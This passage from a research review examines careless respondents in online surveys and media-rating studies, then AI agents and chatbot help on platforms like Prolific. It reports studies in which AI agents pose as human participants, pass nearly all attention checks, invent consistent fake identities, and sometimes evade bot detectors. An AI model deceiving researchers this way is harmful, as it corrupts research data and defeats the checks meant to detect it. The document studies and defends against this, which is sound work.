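Some of the improvement follows directly from what the methods screened for. People who say yes to everything fail the trap questions, so screening with those questions is bound to reduce their number. The automated service similarly checked for unsuitable written answers. The effect of answer order is a fairer test, because none of the methods screened for it and careful people should give much the same answers whichever option comes first. Trap questions and automated screening both roughly halved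 this effect, so they removed many people who weren't reading properly.

Automated screening removed 2.7 times as many people as the trap questions but improved the data by about the same amount. Nobody knows how many of the extra people it removed were honest. After removal by trap questions, the data still had an order effect of three points, so some careless answers probably remained.

Voter-file matching made the data worse. About half the participants declined to give their contact details, and this group was more careful: only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents also supplied details that matched a real voter. A strict rule can therefore remove most of a sample and still increase the share of careless people in it.

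Screening didn't always make the results more accurate, either. Before screening, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were tied at 48% each among people who said they had voted. Trump won the election by about two points. Screening with trap questions gave Harris a three-point lead, and automated screening gave her a six-point lead. Mercer suggests that Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the genuine participants, while bogus respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner, so the two errors had partly cancelled out before screening. Removing careless raters could likewise make a media study's average less representative of the public if the remaining raters are unusual.

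### Who fails the checks

In Mercer's survey, people who said they were aged 18 to 29 or Hispanic were especially likely to fail the trap questions and the automated screening. The failure rate on trap questions was 22 percentage points higher for self-described Hispanic participants than for non-Hispanic White participants, and nine points higher for men than for women.

According to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, 24% of people who described themselves as Hispanic in an earlier Pew study said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 12% of adults under 30. Bogus respondents often claim to belong to groups that researchers want to recruit, and people who say yes to everything will also say yes when asked if they are Hispanic. These figures therefore don't mean that young or Hispanic people answer surveys carelessly. Anyone who studies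 failure rates by group needs demographic details from a source other than the suspicious answers.

The education group flagged most often depended on the method. Compared with people who had some college education, trap questions flagged graduates 11 points more often and people with a high school education or less seven points more often. Automated screening flagged people with a high school education or less most often, 13 points more than graduates. A single check is therefore a poor guide to how education affects attention.

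There is less evidence on language. Lemerle and colleagues excluded non-native English speakers but don't say how many of the 39 people they removed were non-native speakers. They had already set Prolific's filters to admit only people whose first language was English, so any non-native speakers who remained must have given inconsistent information about themselves or passed the filters some other way.

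In media studies, rules based on agreement could also remove more people from one group than from others for reasons unrelated to carelessness. In the film dialogue test, for example, they could remove more of the older listeners if most of the panel were young. A table comparing the age, language and equipment of removed and kept raters would show whether this happened.

### Setting the rules in advance and reporting both results

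A researcher who chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the scores can unintentionally choose the one that gives the result they like best. Suppose two systems are equally good and the researcher tests for a difference at the usual 5% level, once with all the raters and once with a stricter rule that keeps half of them. The chance that at least one test finds a false difference is about 8%. With five cut-offs that keep 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the raters, it is about 14%. These figures assume that the rules are unrelated to which system raters prefer. A rule that removes raters who prefer one system can make a false difference much more likely.

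Registering the study in advance prevents much of this. Before collecting any ratings, the researcher posts a dated plan on a public registry, stating the checks, what counts as failing them, and what will happen to the data of people who fail. Readers can then compare the plan with the published analysis. The plan should define each rule exactly, since a rule like "unrealistic completion time" still lets the researcher choose the cutoff after seeing the ratings.

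*SCOOTER*'s numerical limits are a good model for such a plan. Its raters also knew before they started that the study contained attention checks and what would happen if they failed them. The paper recommends additional limits, such as removing people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image or give the same answer at least 11 times in a row. The researchers derived these from their own completed experiments, so other researchers can adopt them in advance. By contrast, Thomas and colleagues say they set their correlation limit of 0.55 "empirically", which suggests they looked at the data first.

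A registered rule can still be a bad one. Removing everyone who prefers the less popular voice is circular even if the researcher announced the rule in advance. If an unexpected problem such as a software fault scrambles some people's answers, the researcher can remove those answers and explain the change, even though the plan didn't mention it.

The simplest protection is to publish the results with and without exclusions, as Mercer did. A media study could report three sets of averages: one for everyone who finished, one after removing people who failed checks unrelated to their opinions, and one after removing outliers. *SCOOTER* also asks researchers to report how many people they filtered out. This takes little extra work because the researcher already has the data.

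If all three sets put the systems in the same order, readers needn't worry much about the choice of rule. If the order changes only when the researcher removes people who failed the instructed-answer questions, carelessness is a likely explanation. If it changes only after outlier removal, a minority of raters may have sincerely preferred the losing system, and the researcher should look at their ratings before discarding them.

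## AI-assisted and automated responses on rating platforms

All these exclusion rules assume that a person gave the ratings, however carelessly. But a rater can enter answers from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or an AI agent (a program that operates a web browser) can complete the whole study. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can finish one survey from a link much more easily than it can remain on a platform for months, where it needs an account, a credible history and behaviour that doesn't look odd across many studies. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. When an agent completes a test survey, this shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

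### What automated respondents can do

The best-known demonstration is Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Westwood built an automated respondent and gave it 20 attention checks from published papers, 300 times each, with a new fictional identity each time. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. The study also reports a total of 43,800 evaluations, which includes questions other than attention checks. If failures were independent, a rule that removes anyone who fails two of four checks would catch about one such session in 60,000.

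The respondent also answered no to every impossible claim, such as having visited the moon, so trap questions like those in the Pew survey would have missed it.

Its invented demographics were also consistent, so a demographic table based on them could look ordinary. Average reported rent rose from $591 a month in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest. Identities over 65 reported three children on average but no time at children's sports events, presumably because the children had grown up.

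Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can check the central result. Withholding it is understandable, since the tool could help people commit fraud. Other researchers have found similar results with different agents. For example, in *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research*, traditional attention checks caught only 2.3% of 526 agents.

*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a survey with one page of written questions and one of pictures, each containing an attention check. Three small language models that could not process images made 200 attempts each. They passed both checks in every attempt they completed. They could pass the picture check because the web page's code described the pictures in words. When the researchers removed those descriptions,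 the models still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the picture questions fell towards chance.

Panda and colleagues also tried three models that could process images. Two never finished the survey. The third finished some attempts and still did well on the picture check after the descriptions were removed. All the models were small enough to run on one computer, so the two failures are weak evidence about what today's best agents can do.

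There seem to be no published tests of AI agents rating the quality of generated speech, images or video on a crowdsourcing platform. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* describes programs that completed three standard tasks. The same researchers had earlier suggested, based on unusual response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, but they now accept that this evidence was insufficient.

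In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent build sentences by repeatedly choosing between two words. The agent's average speed and accuracy were close to people's, but software that combined many measures, including how response times changed with the sentence, separated the agent's data from people's perfectly. After the researchers told the agent to imitate the human patterns used for detection, the software still identified 90% of its data. A similar approach, such as comparing how quickly raters respond to faults of different sizes, might work for media but would need testing.

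### How often people consult a chatbot

The best evidence on real use comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a study. A language model then classified these conversations by whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. Its classifications agreed fairly well with a human coder's (kappa 0.76).

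The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of them, or 1.0%, and the rate did not rise detectably over time. But 68% of the participants had used it at least once, which is possible because the average participant made about 1,750 submissions. The difference between counting people and counting submissions also helps explain why surveys give much higher numbers. Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions.

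The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven. Removing the heaviest users would cut the overall rate to 0.4%, but a researcher who sees each person in only one study is unlikely to identify them. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms combine warning signs from many studies.

About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers. Prolific's detector for chatbot-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would not check these answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, about the same as for unassisted ones. They also approved all 60 submissions for which the chat showed that the study prohibited AI. A high approval rate therefore does not show that a rater works without a chatbot.

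### Comparisons between platforms

In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that a new detector had flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from elsewhere. The underlying study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, was led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and recruited 5,200 people in 13 groups from ten platforms. Its abstract gives rates of 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% for every other platform.

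Even the Mechanical Turk figure is poor evidence of modern AI agents. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions, which is typical of the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for years. Three chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that differences in the quality of human answers between platforms mattered several times more than agents or chatbot help.

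Prolific had a stake in this result because it funded the study, supplied the detector and employs two of the authors. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and told Retraction Watch that the claims cannot be verified because outside researchers have no access to the detector. Outsiders also cannot fully check Westwood's agent, which Prolific says the detector would catch.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates with different tests. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and 2.4% of the humans online also failed, agents would make up about 4% of participants on the best platform and 40% on the worst.

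The second assumption is doubtful because people at home may pay less attention than people in a room with a researcher. If 6% of ordinary online participants would fail, the best platform might have no agents. Researchers have blamed bots too readily before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a 2022 paper concluded that less than 3% of its questionnaire responses came from humans. It adds that later papers attributed most poor-quality responses to people.

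### How the findings fit together

The chat histories and Gordon's platform comparison both give rates of around 1% or less for Prolific, but they measure different things. The histories can identify only people who consulted ChatGPT, so they would miss use of other chatbots, which 76% of the participants also used more than once a month, and any agent run outside ChatGPT. Anyone making a living from automated accounts is also unlikely to share their records with researchers. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the rate, since only about 63% of Prolific participants in a separate survey used it that often.

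Gordon's detector checks for signs that a program is operating the browser. It could miss a person who reads an answer from a chatbot on a phone and then clicks it, as well as new agents that behave differently from those in its tests. Adding the two rates would not give a total for AI use, and a particular study could still have a larger problem. But the rates suggest that AI produced only a small share of responses on Prolific up to early 2026.

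Agents may not stay rare in surveys. Some researchers have argued that they are rare because surveys pay less than an agent costs to run. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that completing a survey with an agent cost between the price of the electricity and $1.81, not counting equipment or setup time. People were paid £0.75 to take the same survey. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

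### Ratings made with clicks and sliders

A typical MOS test records only response times and ratings, the data in which AI agents are hardest to spot. Rilla and colleagues ran nine agents 40 times each and compared their answers with those of 3,242 people on Prolific. Written answers separated every agent from the people by a wide margin, but response times and ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 did not.

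Asking raters to answer a question in writing, such as what sounded wrong with the last clip, could help identify AI agents. But honest raters might also use a chatbot to word their answers, so an AI-written comment would not prove that the rater made up the scores.

Attention checks provide less assurance than they used to. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* uses a check in which a voice tells the rater which answer to choose. Speech recognition software could pass it without judging how the voice sounds. A gold question is harder to pass because the score has to reflect a fault in the clip, but software can detect many faults too. A correct answer is therefore evidence that either a person or a program processed the clip.

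Automated ratings may also resemble human ones. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that AI preference ratings were closer to people's for audio than for text, and suggests using them in place of human ratings for both. A rule that removes outliers would probably not catch such ratings. Including them might hardly change a study's averages, but the study would partly measure a model's prediction of human opinion, which may be wrong for new kinds of generated media.

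Agents that run on the same model could distort scores more than random clickers because they may share a preference. In the earlier example, people preferred system A to system B by 0.4 points. If automated raters all preferred B by one point, B would win once they supplied more than 29% of the ratings. If people preferred A by only 0.1 points, about 9% would be enough. Agents that gave similar scores would also raise inter-rater agreement, which could make the data look more reliable even as they became less accurate.

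At the rates seen on Prolific, AI responses have little effect on averages. If 1% of ratings came from AI, a MOS could shift by at most 0.04 points, and only if every AI rating was 5 where a person would have given 1. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% AI assistance shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the same reduction that 10% random answers would cause. In another simulation, 4.4% assistance made a result 2.3 percentage points too high, so AI answers do not always weaken an effect.

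Raters also have little reason to consult a chatbot for most quality ratings, because moving a slider is quicker than uploading a clip and asking about it. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Tests of whether an image is real or generated are a likely exception, especially if they pay for correct answers as HYPE did. Some AI models are now better than young adults at spotting generated portraits, so a rater who consulted one could earn more and make the generator's images seem less convincing than people find them.

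AI agents could also distort comparisons between demographic groups. An agent claiming to be 70 might rate clips the way its model predicts a 70-year-old would, creating a difference between age groups that reflects a stereotype rather than anyone's hearing. Westwood's results show that checking the rater's answers for consistency would not reveal this.

### What the platforms promise

CloudResearch says its Connect service requires government identification and a matching selfie before anyone can take surveys, a step it says AI agents can't complete. It also says it monitors devices, mouse movements and typing. This monitoring matters more than the identity check, which can establish that a real person opened the account but not who or what answers a study months later.

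Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss". But Prolific pays in credits, and only for submissions that its own bot check flags, so researchers get nothing for an agent that the check misses. The study must also use one of four survey tools, which don't include Gorilla, the tool used in the customer-service voice study. Prolific advises against using the bot check in studies that require assistive technology, because it may wrongly flag participants.

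The company says the check was 100% accurate in testing. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes the test, which compared 125 people with five agents that each took a survey 25 times.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
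| Questions that people should be unable to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Ordinary attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

The result is promising, but the test was small and Prolific ran it. The human participants all had very high approval ratings, so ordinary raters might trigger more false alarms. Even for people like these, zero errors in 125 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. Prolific also built the only agent designed to avoid detection, and an outsider might build one that behaves differently. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against people who are trying to beat them. Quirk's (2026) published slides describing a planned contest that could help, in which detectors would try to tell people from agents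 while judges at MIT kept the answers secret.

False alarms matter more when agents are rare. The visual trap questions in *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* caught 97.1% of agents and flagged 4.1% of people. In a study with 990 people and ten agents, they would flag about ten agents and 41 people, so about four out of five flagged raters would be human. These questions could also remove people with poor eyesight more often than others.
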